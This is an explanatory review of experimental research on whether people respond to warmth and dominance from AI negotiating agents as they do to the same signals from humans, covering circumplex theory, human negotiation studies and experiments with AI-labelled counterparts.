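# Whether humans respond to warmth and dominance from AI agents as they do to the same signals from humans

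## The question, the two signals and the three kinds of pairing

When people negotiate, the result depends partly on how friendly each side is and how hard it pushes. Psychologists have studied both for decades in negotiations between people. AI agents, here meaning programs built on language models that hold a conversation and pursue a goal set for them, have begun to negotiate with people in procurement, customer service and dispute resolution. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) ask whether people react to a friendly or forceful agent as they would to a friendly or forceful person, and call the evidence mixed.

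Suppose a firm supplies cardboard boxes to a retailer and hopes to renew its contract. The retailer buys through an AI agent. In one version of the negotiation, the agent thanks the supplier for three years of punctual deliveries, asks how the rise in paper prices has affected the business, and offers 92 cents a box. In the other, it opens with the same 92 cents, calls the price final and tells the supplier to confirm. The supplier might accept in one version and refuse in the other, or reveal more about its costs, or leave. If a human purchasing manager sent the same messages, the supplier would probably also react differently to the two versions. The question is whether the difference is as large with the AI agent as with the human.

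### Warmth and dominance

Here, warmth means friendliness, empathy and attention to the other side's needs, and dominance means assertiveness and pressing one's own interests. Both terms describe a negotiator's behaviour. They are separate qualities, though it is easy to treat them as opposite ends of one scale. Vaccaro and Curhan note that human negotiators often act as if they had to choose between them.

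The interpersonal circumplex, the standard map of interpersonal behaviour, places warmth and dominance at right angles. Timothy Leary drew it in 1957 as a circle of eight traits, with dominance on the vertical axis and warmth (under the name "nurturance") on the horizontal. Gaines, Panter and colleagues (1997) explain in *Evaluating the Circumplexity of Interpersonal Traits* that Leary's traits should have been 45 degrees apart, but some pairs were too close together and others too far apart. J. S. Wiggins revised the map in 1979, keeping the axes but measuring eight new traits that were close to evenly spaced.

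The angles stand for correlations. In Wiggins's ideal pattern, traits on opposite sides of the circle correlate at −1, and traits 90 degrees apart do not correlate at all. Real data come fairly near to this. Among 132 people who rated themselves on Wiggins's adjectives, "ambitious-dominant" correlated at −0.78 with its opposite, "lazy-submissive", and "warm-agreeable" at −0.72 with "cold-quarrelsome". Between "ambitious-dominant" and "warm-agreeable" the correlation was 0.05. So knowing that someone is forceful tells you next to nothing about whether they are kind. (Gaines and colleagues found that a slightly looser circle fitted the data better than the exact one.)

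A negotiator can therefore be warm and firm, warm and yielding, cold and firm, or cold and yielding. Vaccaro and Curhan connect the two axes to old advice about bargaining, matching warmth to concern for the other party and dominance to concern for oneself. They propose testing that advice with AI agents set to chosen levels of each. In the cardboard-box example, the friendly agent is both warmer and less dominant than the forceful one, so a supplier who preferred it might be responding to the thanks, to the missing ultimatum, or to both. To separate these effects, an experiment has to vary one signal while holding the other constant.

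### What a negotiation can yield

A negotiation is distributive if one side's gain is the other's loss, as when the supplier and the retailer argue only about the price per box. If they also negotiate the delivery schedule and the payment date, it becomes integrative, meaning that trades across issues can leave both sides better off. For example, a supplier short of cash might take a lower price in return for payment in ten days instead of sixty. A negotiation that ends without a deal is an impasse.

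Vaccaro and Curhan list three measures of a negotiation's result. Two are economic: the value that one side claims for itself and the joint value that both create. The third is subjective value, which is how satisfied a negotiator is with the outcome, the process, the relationship and their own conduct. They warn that the manner that maximizes one of the three may do badly on another. The question of whether warmth works therefore needs to specify the kind of negotiation and the result that counts.

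### Who is at the table, and who people think is at the table

A negotiation can pair two people (human-human), a person with an AI agent (human-AI), or two AI agents (AI-AI). The title question compares the first two. AI-AI negotiations are also relevant because researchers can run thousands of them cheaply and want to learn something about people from the results.

Human-human and human-AI talks are hard to compare because three things tend to change together: how the counterpart behaves, what people believe it is, and what it actually is. An AI agent may write longer and more effusive messages than a person would. If people respond differently to it, the cause could be the messages themselves or the knowledge that a machine wrote them.

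Comparisons that mix the effects of a partner's behaviour with those of beliefs about the partner can badly mislead. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had university students answer personal questions in writing and read a partner's answers to the same questions. Either other students or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance, and the researchers separately varied whether participants believed the partner was human or AI. On emotional questions, when the partner was labelled human, participants reported more closeness after the AI's answers (4.48 on a nine-point scale) than after the real students' answers (3.85). The AI had disclosed more about its invented characters, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Labelling the partner as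 AI lowered closeness, though closeness still grew over the conversation. Had the researchers compared only honestly labelled humans with honestly labelled AI, these opposing effects would have partly offset each other, and they might have concluded that there was little difference.

The same thing happens when choices have consequences. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Participants played with a human or a bot and received true or false information about which it was. They cooperated more with the bots than with the humans, but this difference disappeared when they learned they were playing with a bot.

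### The comparison in numbers

The remedy is to hold the messages constant and vary two things independently: whether the signal is low or high, and whether people believe a human or an AI sent it. That gives four groups. Let Y be the average response in a group, for instance the share of people who accept an offer. The quantity of interest is then

[Y(human, warm) − Y(human, cold)] − [Y(AI, warm) − Y(AI, cold)]

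Each bracket is a signal effect, which is how much people's behaviour changes when a given counterpart shows more warmth. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference in signal effects. The label effect is how much behaviour changes when the same counterpart, sending the same messages, is described as "AI" instead of "human".

The acceptance rates below are invented, to show how the two come apart.

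| Sender as described to participants | Cold | Warm | Signal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| AI, first scenario | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| AI, second scenario | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

In the first scenario, people accept 10 points less often from the AI than from a human, whether or not the sender is warm. This is the label effect. Warmth adds 15 points for either sender, so the difference in signal effects is zero, and a company could rely on research on people to estimate how much a friendly tone would raise acceptance of its AI. In the second scenario, warmth adds 15 points for a human but only 5 for the AI. The difference in signal effects is 10 points, and the estimate from research on people would be three times the actual effect.

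The same formula works for dominance, with "dominant" and "yielding" in place of "warm" and "cold", but the sign of the result is easy to misread. Suppose, in another invented example, that dominance lowers acceptance by 20 points when it comes from a human and by 5 when it comes from an AI. The formula gives −20 − (−5) = −15. The result is negative even though people respond more strongly to the human, because their response is a drop in acceptance.

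Most research that compares human and artificial partners measures something close to the label effect. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with a human or with an agent that performed equally well. One finding was that people behaved less prosocially towards agents. This is a difference in level, and it would look the same in either of the scenarios above.

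Part of the reason is probably the number of participants needed. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the 10-point difference in the second scenario has a standard error of about 10 points, so it can't be distinguished from noise. A researcher would need roughly 760 people per group, or about 3,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an average label effect of the same size takes a quarter as many people, because its estimate averages over the two levels of warmth. A report of "no significant interaction" between label and signal in a small experiment is therefore usually very weak evidence that no interaction exists.

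### Computers as social actors

Two views of how people treat machines imply different values for this quantity. The older is Computers Are Social Actors, which its best-known advocates, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, set out at length in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures showed rich social behaviour, so a social cue from a machine triggers the same quick response as one from a person. They thought this response was unconscious and universal: "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". They did not mean that users believe the machine has feelings. Taken strictly, the view implies that the difference in signal effects is about zero for both warmth and dominance.

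In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) tested this directly for dominance. They had 48 people, whom a personality test had classed as dominant or submissive, work through the desert survival problem, a standard group exercise, with a computer. One version of the computer used assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The other used questions and suggestions, expressed low confidence and went second. Both versions gave the same information, and every response was scripted.

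Participants recognized the dominant computer as dominant but did not rate it as significantly less warm or less competent than the submissive one. This is some evidence that a machine's dominance can be varied separately from its warmth, though with 24 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference in warmth. When the computer matched their own dominance or submissiveness, participants liked it more and were more satisfied with the interaction and with their own performance.

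Nass and colleagues (1995) concluded that people respond to computer personalities as they would to similar human ones. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because no participant worked with a human partner. The human half of the comparison came from earlier literature, which held that people like those who resemble them. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, compare the 1995 result with a later one by Isbister and Nass (2000), in which people preferred a computer character whose personality complemented their own, and report evidence for both patterns. Psychologists have described both patterns among humans as well. If either preference can count as a human-like response, the claim that people respond to computers as they do to humans is very hard to refute without a human partner in the same experiment.

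The replication record is also weak, at least for politeness. In a 1994 experiment by the same group, with ten people per condition, participants rated a computer tutor more favourably when the tutor's own machine asked for the rating than when an identical machine next door did (5.6 against 4.5 on an index out of 10), as if they were being polite to it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original scripts with 132 participants and got 5.7 in both conditions. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an open-science atlas of replications, lists one attempt to reproduce the effect with a robot, by Leichtmann and Nitsch in 2020, and marks it as failed.

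Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a technology socially while it is new to them and stop once they are used to it, in which case chatbots will lose the effect too. This is possible, but the replication doesn't establish it. Participants in 2022 may have assumed that networked computers share their data and so been equally polite to both machines, as Heyselaar acknowledges. The experiment also used a machine deliberately stripped of social cues, which never called itself "I" and never mentioned emotions. An agent that thanks a supplier and asks about paper prices gives people much more to respond to, so the null result is weak evidence about such agents. The failed replication does weaken the claim that the response is automatic and universal.

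Some evidence suggests that people treat current AI socially, but less so as an interaction continues. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites work by Lazebnik and colleagues in which people's politeness towards AI declined during the interaction, and did so faster than it does between humans. If responses to warmth fade in the same way, a one-message experiment could find no difference between the effects of warmth from an AI and from a human, where a long negotiation would find one.

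### The threshold model

The rival forecast, the threshold model of social influence, comes from research on virtual reality. Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed it in 2002, and *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing* (Blascovich and Beall, 2010) restates it. Blascovich and Beall call a digital figure an "avatar" if people believe a real person controls it and an "agent" if they believe only a program does. In the model, social influence begins once belief in a person and the realism of the figure's communication together pass a threshold. An avatar therefore needs only a little realism to influence people, while an agent needs more, and its realism must be nearly perfect when the matter is important to the person.

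People's beliefs about whether a human controls a virtual figure affect their deliberate responses to it, but not their reflexes. They flinch when a figure throws a punch, whether or not they think anyone is behind it, and they keep a polite distance from figures they know to be programs.

Accepting a price is deliberate, and a contract renewal matters a lot to a supplier. The model therefore suggests the second scenario in the table, in which warmth from a known AI affects concessions less than the same warmth from a person. The strength of that prediction depends on what counts as realism in a text chat. Blascovich and Beall based the concept first on movement, then on bodily form, then on photographic likeness, none of which a text-only negotiator has. If fluent, responsive language can substitute for these, current AI agents may well meet the threshold, and the model's prediction would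 then match that of Reeves and Nass. If it can't, the gap should appear more in what people concede than in their brief irritation at being told to confirm. An experiment that recorded only the irritation could not distinguish the two views.

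## What warmth and dominance do between human negotiators

Warmth seems to help human negotiators when the two sides have something to trade, but it can cost them money when they are only bargaining over price. Dominance wins concessions mainly from people who need the deal. The evidence for both claims is uneven, partly because many experiments changed warmth and dominance at the same time.

### How warmth can enlarge a deal

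The usual explanation for why warmth helps is that people trust a warm negotiator more, so they say which issues matter most to them, and once both sides know each other's priorities they can trade one issue against another.

Suppose the box supplier and the retailer must agree on a price, between 88 and 96 cents, and a payment date, between 10 and 50 days after delivery. The supplier is short of cash, so it gains 30 points for every ten days sooner it is paid, but only 10 points for every two cents more on the price. The retailer cares more about price, gaining 30 points for every two cents less and 10 points for every ten days' delay. Each side scores zero on an issue if it gets its worst result.

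| Deal | Supplier's points | Retailer's points | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 cents, 30 days | 20 + 60 = 80 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 160 |
| 88 cents, 10 days | 0 + 120 = 120 | 120 + 0 = 120 | 240 |
| 88 cents, 20 days | 0 + 90 = 90 | 120 + 10 = 130 | 220 |

If neither side reveals its priorities, they may well meet halfway on both issues and get 80 points each. If both reveal them, the supplier can give way completely on price in return for payment in ten days, and each gets 120. The last row shows why people hesitate to be open. There the supplier admits that it needs cash, while the retailer keeps quiet about how much it cares about price and offers payment in 20 days. The supplier still does better than by meeting halfway, but the retailer takes 50 of the 60 extra points. Trust matters because being open is safer with someone who won't exploit it.

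Research on cooperative negotiators fits this account. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (Jeong, Minson and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier studies in which pairs with cooperative motives trusted each other, exchanged information and reached higher joint totals than competitive pairs. Researchers in those studies usually created these motives by telling both negotiators to consider the other's interests, or by paying them for the joint result. Such instructions and payments change what people offer as well as how they sound. The studies therefore show that two people who care about each other's results do well jointly, but they provide little evidence of what one person gains by being friendly to an ordinary counterpart.

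*The three faces of Eve* (Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson, 2006) came closer to testing a friendly manner. In its first experiment, 137 pairs of executive MBA students played a property developer and a carpentry contractor in a dispute over money. The researchers coached one or both members of each pair to be positive, negative or unemotional. Among the pairs that settled, 92% of the positive ones expected to do business again, compared with 71% of the negative and 74% of the unemotional ones. But the coaching sheet recommended leaving the other party feeling good for the sake of future negotiations, so some of the positive pairs may have been following that advice. Friendliness had no clear effect on whether pairs settled, with 17% of positive, 21% of negative and 24% of unemotional pairs reaching an impasse.

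### Friendly wording when only the price is at stake

In a distributive negotiation there is nothing to trade, so the main benefit of openness disappears. Jeong and colleagues tested the effect of friendliness in this setting by sending the same first offer, 80% of the asking price, to 775 people selling used iPhones on Craigslist, a classified ads site. Each seller received either a "warm and friendly" or a "tough and firm" message. About 31% of sellers agreed to some discount, whichever message they received. Those sellers gave tough buyers 75% of the requested discount and warm buyers 66%.

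That gap is small in money. The average phone cost $435, so a buyer was asking for about $87 off, and nine percentage points of $87 is roughly $8. (Jeong and colleagues put the extra saving at $35, which doesn't fit their own definition of the measure.)

The effect was much larger in the laboratory, where buyers and sellers bargained by chat over an antique sugar bowl. All buyers opened at $250, but warm buyers ended up paying $397 on average and tough buyers $347. Sellers already asked warm buyers for more in their first counteroffers ($471, compared with $414 for tough buyers). Although warm buyers paid more, sellers reported enjoying the two kinds of buyer about equally (3.35 and 3.32 on a five-point scale). These figures come from 70 of the original 98 pairs. The researchers dropped the rest, mostly because the software failed or the buyer opened with the wrong amount.

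Most people would overestimate how well a warm opening message works for a buyer. Jeong and colleagues paid other participants to guess which of two opening messages had led to the better result for the buyer. When participants picked the warm message, they were right only 33% of the time.

Outside raters found the tough messages far more dominant than the warm ones, so the experiment compared buyers who were warm and yielding with buyers who were cold and firm. It therefore can't show that warmth alone costs buyers money. Jeong and colleagues suspect that dominance explains the result. They argue that sellers took politeness as a sign that the buyer had little power and needed the deal. If so, a buyer who was both warm and firm might have done as well as the tough ones, but no buyer in the experiment had instructions to be both.

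Harvard placed Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, on leave in 2023 and requested the retraction of four other articles over concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing. Some of her collaborators set up a website, Many Co-Authors, to collect information on who handled the data in each joint paper. The other three authors state there that Gino was not involved in collecting data for any of the four studies, though the site does not vet such answers. One of the three, Michael Yeomans, announced a full independent audit in November 2023, but the site links to a plan for the audit, not a result. No independent replication of the experiments appears to exist. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is quite uncertain.

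Research on personality has found a similar pattern. According to Vaccaro and Curhan, Barry and Friedman found in 1998 that agreeableness, a trait close to warmth, was a liability in distributive bargaining but not in integrative bargaining. Jeong and colleagues make a stronger claim about the same research, that agreeable people did well in integrative settings. Either way, the finding is a correlation. Agreeable people may make softer offers as well as write softer messages, and the offers alone could explain why they did worse in distributive bargaining.

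### Friendly, neutral and hostile

Vaccaro and Curhan contrast the results of Jeong and colleagues with a finding by Kopelman and colleagues that displays of positive emotion helped close deals. The two findings are more compatible than they first appear, because in the second experiment by Kopelman and colleagues, hostility roughly halved the number of deals while friendliness had no measurable advantage over a neutral manner. Managers imagined that they were about to get married and watched a two-minute video in which their caterer raised an earlier estimate from $14,000 to $16,995 and asked them to take it or leave it. The same actor delivered the same content in a friendly, neutral or hostile manner. Of those who saw the friendly caterer, 53% accepted, compared with 56% for the neutral caterer and 26% for the hostile one.

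The comparison between friendly and neutral comes close to isolating the effect of warmth. Viewers rated the two versions equally insistent (4.87 and 4.86 on a seven-point scale) but found the friendly caterer much friendlier (4.88 against 2.38). With just over 90 people in each group, a modest effect is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 18 percentage points to a gain of about 11.

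In a third experiment, 82 MBA students could make the caterer a counteroffer. When she was hostile, 52% refused to go above the original $14,000, compared with 14% when she was friendly and 22% when she was neutral. Students with the hostile caterer also said they would be less disappointed than those with the friendly one if she turned them down.

Jeong and colleagues found that friendly buyers did worse than firm ones, while Kopelman and colleagues found that friendly sellers did better than hostile ones. These findings can both be true because a firm buyer can send a curt message that names a price without insulting the seller.

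### When anger wins concessions

Anger is both cold and dominant. The caterer's customers punished something like it, but in other settings people concede to it. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004), 128 students sold a batch of mobile phones by computer, bargaining for points over the price, the warranty and the service contract. Three times during the talks, they read what they believed was the buyer's private comment on how things were going. Angry buyers wrote comments such as "This offer makes me really angry", happy buyers expressed satisfaction, and others showed no emotion. All the buyers made the same offers.

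*Emotion in social conflict* (van Kleef, 2004) reports that students demanded an average of 490 points from the angry buyer, 540 from the unemotional one and 553 from the happy one. Between the first and last rounds, they lowered their demands by 210 points for the angry buyer and 122 for the happy one. They did not like the angry buyer, whom they rated 1.68 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the happy one. An independent replication, *Boosheid en blijdschap in onderhandelingen* (Pollmann, van Amelsvoort et al., 2017), found almost the same pattern, with a medium-sized effect.

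The students believed the buyer was another student, but it was a computer program. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a counterpart they think is human, and later researchers could compare this with how people respond to one openly described as a computer.

Van Kleef and colleagues explain the concessions by "tracking", which means using any available clues to guess the worst deal the other side would accept. A buyer who is angry about an offer probably can't offer much more, so a seller who wants a deal concedes. A happy buyer seems able to offer more. Their second experiment supported this explanation over the simpler idea that emotions spread from one negotiator to the other. Students who faced an angry buyer became angrier themselves but still conceded more.

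If anger works by making someone seem hard to satisfy, it should work best on people who can't easily go elsewhere. Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006) tested this in *Get mad and get more than even*, first with a written scenario and then in face-to-face negotiations where they advised one person in each pair to show either anger or no emotion. Anger drew larger concessions only from people with poor alternatives. A supplier with no other large customer might give way to an angry purchasing manager, but would have little reason to if a second retailer were waiting.

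Negotiators may not need anger to win concessions. Stanford GSB (2012) describes later research by Sinaceur, Margaret Neale and colleagues in which a simple threat won more concessions than anger did. This suggests that people respond to information about what the other side will do, and that anger conveys this information fairly poorly.

### When pressure backfires

In two studies, people conceded more as the other negotiator's anger grew more intense, up to a point, and then conceded less (Medical Xpress, 2018). One study had 226 students negotiate face to face, and the other had 170 people negotiate online. Neuroscience News' *A Little Anger in Negotiations Pays* gives the researchers' explanation that moderate anger made the negotiator seem tough, while intense anger seemed inappropriate. Anger also left people feeling worse about the relationship.

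Culture affects what seems inappropriate. In experiments described by ScienceBlog, Asian and Asian American participants conceded less to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one. When the researchers told participants beforehand that expressing anger was acceptable, the participants conceded more. Pressure can also provoke reactance, in which people resist because they feel someone is taking away their freedom to choose.

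A person who takes offence may walk away, but the early experiments on anger could not detect this because, as Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) point out, they did not allow an impasse. If, hypothetically, anger raised the value of a deal by 10% but lowered the chance of getting one from 90% to 80%, the average result would fall from 0.90 to 0.88 of the value of a calm deal. Researchers who measured only concessions would still conclude that anger worked.

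There is less evidence that people retaliate. Van Dijk and colleagues reported in 2008 that people offered less to an angry bargaining partner than to a happy one when they had little to lose from a rejection. Skorb and colleagues (2020) repeated that experiment under three protocols in *Many Labs 5*, and the effect averaged one ninth of its original size. It is safer to say that showing anger gains negotiators little from people who don't need the deal than that those people reliably punish it.

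Several differences between the two experiments could explain why hostility did so badly for the caterer, and comparing the results can't separate their effects. Her customers had heard of another company that was free on the day, whereas the phone sellers had no other buyer and could enter a prize draw only if they reached a deal. The phone buyer was angry about an offer, while the caterer was antagonistic towards the customer. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) argue that people respond differently to anger at their proposal and anger at themselves. The phone sellers also thought they were reading private remarks, so they had little reason to suspect a bluff.

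### Complementarity

Psychologists who work with the interpersonal circumplex, which has a warmth axis and a dominance axis, predict that people generally answer warmth with warmth, coldness with coldness, dominance with submission, and submission with dominance. They call this pattern complementarity.

In bargaining, the prediction about dominance has fairly good support. Van Kleef cites a dozen studies, published between 1967 and 1994, showing that people demand more from an opponent who seems soft and less from one who seems tough. Negotiation researchers call this mismatching. It occurs especially when people don't know the opponent's payoffs or limits, so it looks more like a guess about how far the opponent will go than a social reflex. This matters for AI agents because the guess only makes sense if an agent's manner reveals something about its limits.

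Negotiators return warmth mostly in words and feelings. In the sugar-bowl negotiations, sellers' first replies were more polite to warm buyers than to tough ones. The difference faded by the later messages, and the politeness never led to a better price for the buyer. The phone sellers who faced a happy buyer became happier and demanded the most. A friendly reply is therefore poor evidence that a concession will follow.

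Complementarity also has limits. Many of the caterer's customers responded to hostility with an extreme demand of their own instead of submitting. The prediction seems to hold best when the dominant side is firm without being insulting and the other side wants to avoid an impasse.

The table gives the human baseline. Because the effects differ so much between settings, a comparison with an AI counterpart has to use the same setting.

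| Signal | Setting | Effect on the other side | Condition or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Integrative negotiation | More trust and information, higher joint total | Evidence mostly from pairs in which both had reason to cooperate |
| Warm instead of firm wording | Distributive negotiation | Smaller concessions | The warm messages also seemed less dominant; no known replication |
| Friendly instead of neutral manner | Take-it-or-leave-it offer | No clear change in acceptance (53% against 56%) | Equally insistent in both versions |
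| Hostile instead of neutral manner | Take-it-or-leave-it offer | Acceptance falls from 56% to 26% | An uncertain alternative was available |
| Anger | Negotiation with counteroffers | Larger concessions, worse impression | Works on people with poor alternatives, if the anger is moderate and seems appropriate |

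## How people treat a counterpart they believe is an AI

People usually give less to a counterpart they believe is an AI than to one they believe is human, even before it has shown any warmth or dominance, but on average they seem to trust it about as much. The effect of this belief on what people accept is much less clear than its effect on what they offer.

### Less generosity, similar trust

The broadest evidence is the meta-analysis of human and artificial partners mentioned earlier, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found 162 suitable studies and could pool 146 of them, which gave 468 effect sizes. The agents ranged from robots to programs with no visible form.

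The table gives the results that matter most for negotiation, using figures from the 2025 preprint, which pooled the same number of studies. The effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means people showed less of the response towards the agent.

| Response | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
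| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Liking | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Trust, as shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Trust, as people report it | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |

The effect on prosocial behaviour is fairly large. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person dealing with an agent was less generous than about 74% of the people dealing with a human. Only nine studies measured this effect, but their results varied little more than expected by chance.

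People share less with agents than with humans but play strategically against both in much the same way, probably because sharing often brings the giver nothing. In a dictator game, one player splits a sum of money and the other has no say, so the only reason to share is concern for the other player. When the partner can respond, people also have a selfish reason to treat it decently. Negotiators have both reasons, so these averages don't show how they will treat an AI.

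The result for trust is an average over studies whose findings differ. Zhou and colleagues estimate that real differences between studies, rather than sampling error, account for 61% of the variation in behavioural trust and 77% in reported trust, so people may trust agents less in some settings and more in others. The evidence for no average difference is strong for behavioural trust and self-disclosure, but ambiguous for reported trust.

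Self-disclosure in these studies means revealing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences. This is different from revealing one's priorities in a negotiation. A supplier might tell a retailer's AI agent about a stressful year and still hide a cash shortage.

People also judge agents more harshly when they only imagine them. In studies that described a partner in writing, participants rated agents much lower than humans on qualities such as rapport and empathy (−0.71), but studies with real-time interaction found no clear difference (0.08). *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) describes a study of imagined job negotiations by Sondern and colleagues (2025), in which participants expected less trust and lower subjective value with an AI counterpart than with a human one. The imagined setting may explain that result. Real opponents may even be easier to deal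 with when they are agents. In the six pooled studies of satisfaction where the partner was an opponent, people were more satisfied with the interaction when the opponent was an agent (0.49).

The meta-analysis has two weaknesses as a guide to the label effect today. The pooled studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, so most used agents far less fluent than those that now negotiate. In many studies, the agent also looked or sounded different from the human. People liked agents clearly less than humans when the two looked different (−0.54), but hardly less when they looked the same (−0.06). Some of the average gap is therefore a response to appearance, which would not arise in a text-only negotiation.

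### Smaller offers

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States bargain online in groups of three. Every player was human, but the screen labelled each opponent as "Human" or "AI". Players did not know their own label, so they could not behave differently because of it.

In each round the group had 12 points to divide. Any two players could close a deal by settling on the same split for ten seconds, and anyone outside the deal got nothing. Players made proposals by moving around a grid of possible splits and could not send messages. The points lost value steadily and were worthless after two minutes, so players had reason to settle quickly. Each group kept the same members and labels for ten rounds.

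In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned 72.5 pence a round on average, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence of players labelled human. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind made unequal offers from the start, opening with 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". The gap narrowed little over ten rounds with the same partners.

Players labelled AI earned less than players labelled human, and worse terms in the deals they joined accounted for about 71% of the gap. They were in the final deal almost as often (83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2%), but they earned less from it, even when all three players accepted it. By contrast, Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues found in an earlier experiment with the same game that women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out of deals.

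The AI label seems to reduce a player's earnings most when others can favour a "human" rival. Players labelled AI earned 76.8 pence in groups where everyone had that label, but 65.9 pence when both opponents were labelled human. Players labelled human earned more in mixed groups (87.9 pence) than in groups where everyone was labelled human (80.5 pence). In mixed groups, the labels therefore seem mostly to have shifted money from "AI" players to "human" ones.

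Godazgar and colleagues cannot tell why people offered the "AI" less. Players may have expected a machine to accept less, or cared less about treating it fairly. Players did not clearly exploit the "AI" once they had a deal. In two-player deals, people facing one opponent of each kind kept 5.37 points with an "AI" partner and 5.26 with a "human" one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The main finding is fairly solid because the sample was large, the researchers had registered the prediction in advance, and only 9% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the AI labels. But almost a third of the people who joined a group are missing from the analysis, mostly because they or a fellow player dropped out. If dropping out depended on the label, the estimate could be biased.

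Fu and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction with a real AI opponent. They recruited 78 people in Osaka, mostly students, and had them bargain over 100 points for ten rounds, either with each other or with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4. One player made an offer, which the other could accept or counter. They could exchange at most three offers, and each delay cut the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%.

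If both players cared only about their own points, the first would offer just 16. The first player could take all 100 points with the last offer, but they would be worth only 36 after two delays. To prevent this, the second player's counteroffer would have to give the first player 60 points, which would also be worth 36 after one delay. That would leave the second player 40 points, worth 16 to that player after the delay, so an opening offer of 16 is enough.

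People offered both kinds of opponent much more than this, on average 41.7 points to a human and 38.2 to the AI. Equal splits were three times as common with a human opponent (27 of 130 opening offers, compared with 9 of 130). The AI rejected 17% of offers below half, so a careful player had a selfish reason not to offer it too little, and the 38.2 average doesn't show that people felt generous towards it.

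The average offer to the AI was about 8% lower here, compared with 28% in the three-player game. The third player could explain much of the difference between the two results. In a group of three, someone can give less to the "AI" and more to the "human" without keeping any more for themselves, whereas in a pair they keep whatever they withhold from the AI. But the experiments also differed in country, rules and size, so this is a guess.

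Fu and colleagues cite a similar result by Dvorak and colleagues (2025), who found that people offered less when a language model decided whether to accept. It therefore seems safe to expect people to offer somewhat less to a counterpart they know is an AI, though how much less depends heavily on the setting.

### Accepting, refusing and avoiding

The evidence on what people accept from an AI is mixed. In the Osaka experiment, people accepted 86.0% of opening offers that gave them less than half when the offers came from the AI, and 85.3% when they came from humans. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a repeated ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. According to Fu and colleagues, participants in that study rejected unfavourable offers more often when they came from an AI, and rejected favourable offers less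 often.

In the last five rounds in Osaka, however, people were less likely to accept an unfair offer from a human than from the AI. Fu and colleagues suggest that, with experience, people came to see stingy humans, but not the AI, as deliberately unfair. Consistent with this, participants who faced the AI reported less anger and disappointment, and those who faced humans were more likely to say they had retaliated against unfair offers. But each version of the experiment had only 26 participants, so both the overall similarity and the later difference are uncertain.

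People also reached a deal more often with the AI. Human pairs failed to agree in 11 of 130 rounds, and people facing the AI in 5 of 260. This may be because the AI made better counteroffers. When it rejected an opening offer, it proposed to give its opponent 58 points on average, while humans who rejected an offer from another human proposed 27. People's belief that they were facing an AI therefore probably doesn't fully explain the difference, if it contributed at all.

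Some people would rather not bargain with an AI at all. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei and colleagues (2022) ran an ultimatum experiment with 480 participants and let the responders choose whom to bargain with. Fu and colleagues report that many responders preferred a human to an autonomous AI even when this cost them money. An experiment that assigns everyone a counterpart can't detect such avoidance. A firm whose suppliers can sell to others may lose some of them before its AI agent makes an offer.

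### When a person gets the AI's money

In most commercial negotiations, an AI agent's gains go to somebody. If people offer an AI less because they think nobody is on the other side, they might treat it better once they know a person benefits. The experimental results on this seem to conflict.

Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. Fu and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, found that people accepted 97.6% of an AI's unfair opening offers when its earnings might go to another participant, compared with 86.0% otherwise. People's own opening offers barely changed, averaging 38.3 points instead of 38.2.

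Godazgar and colleagues found no clear benefit from describing AI agents as acting on behalf of human players. They told half the groups that there might be AI agents among the players, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. Players labelled AI earned 16.0 pence less than players labelled human under the first description, and 14.8 pence less under the second.

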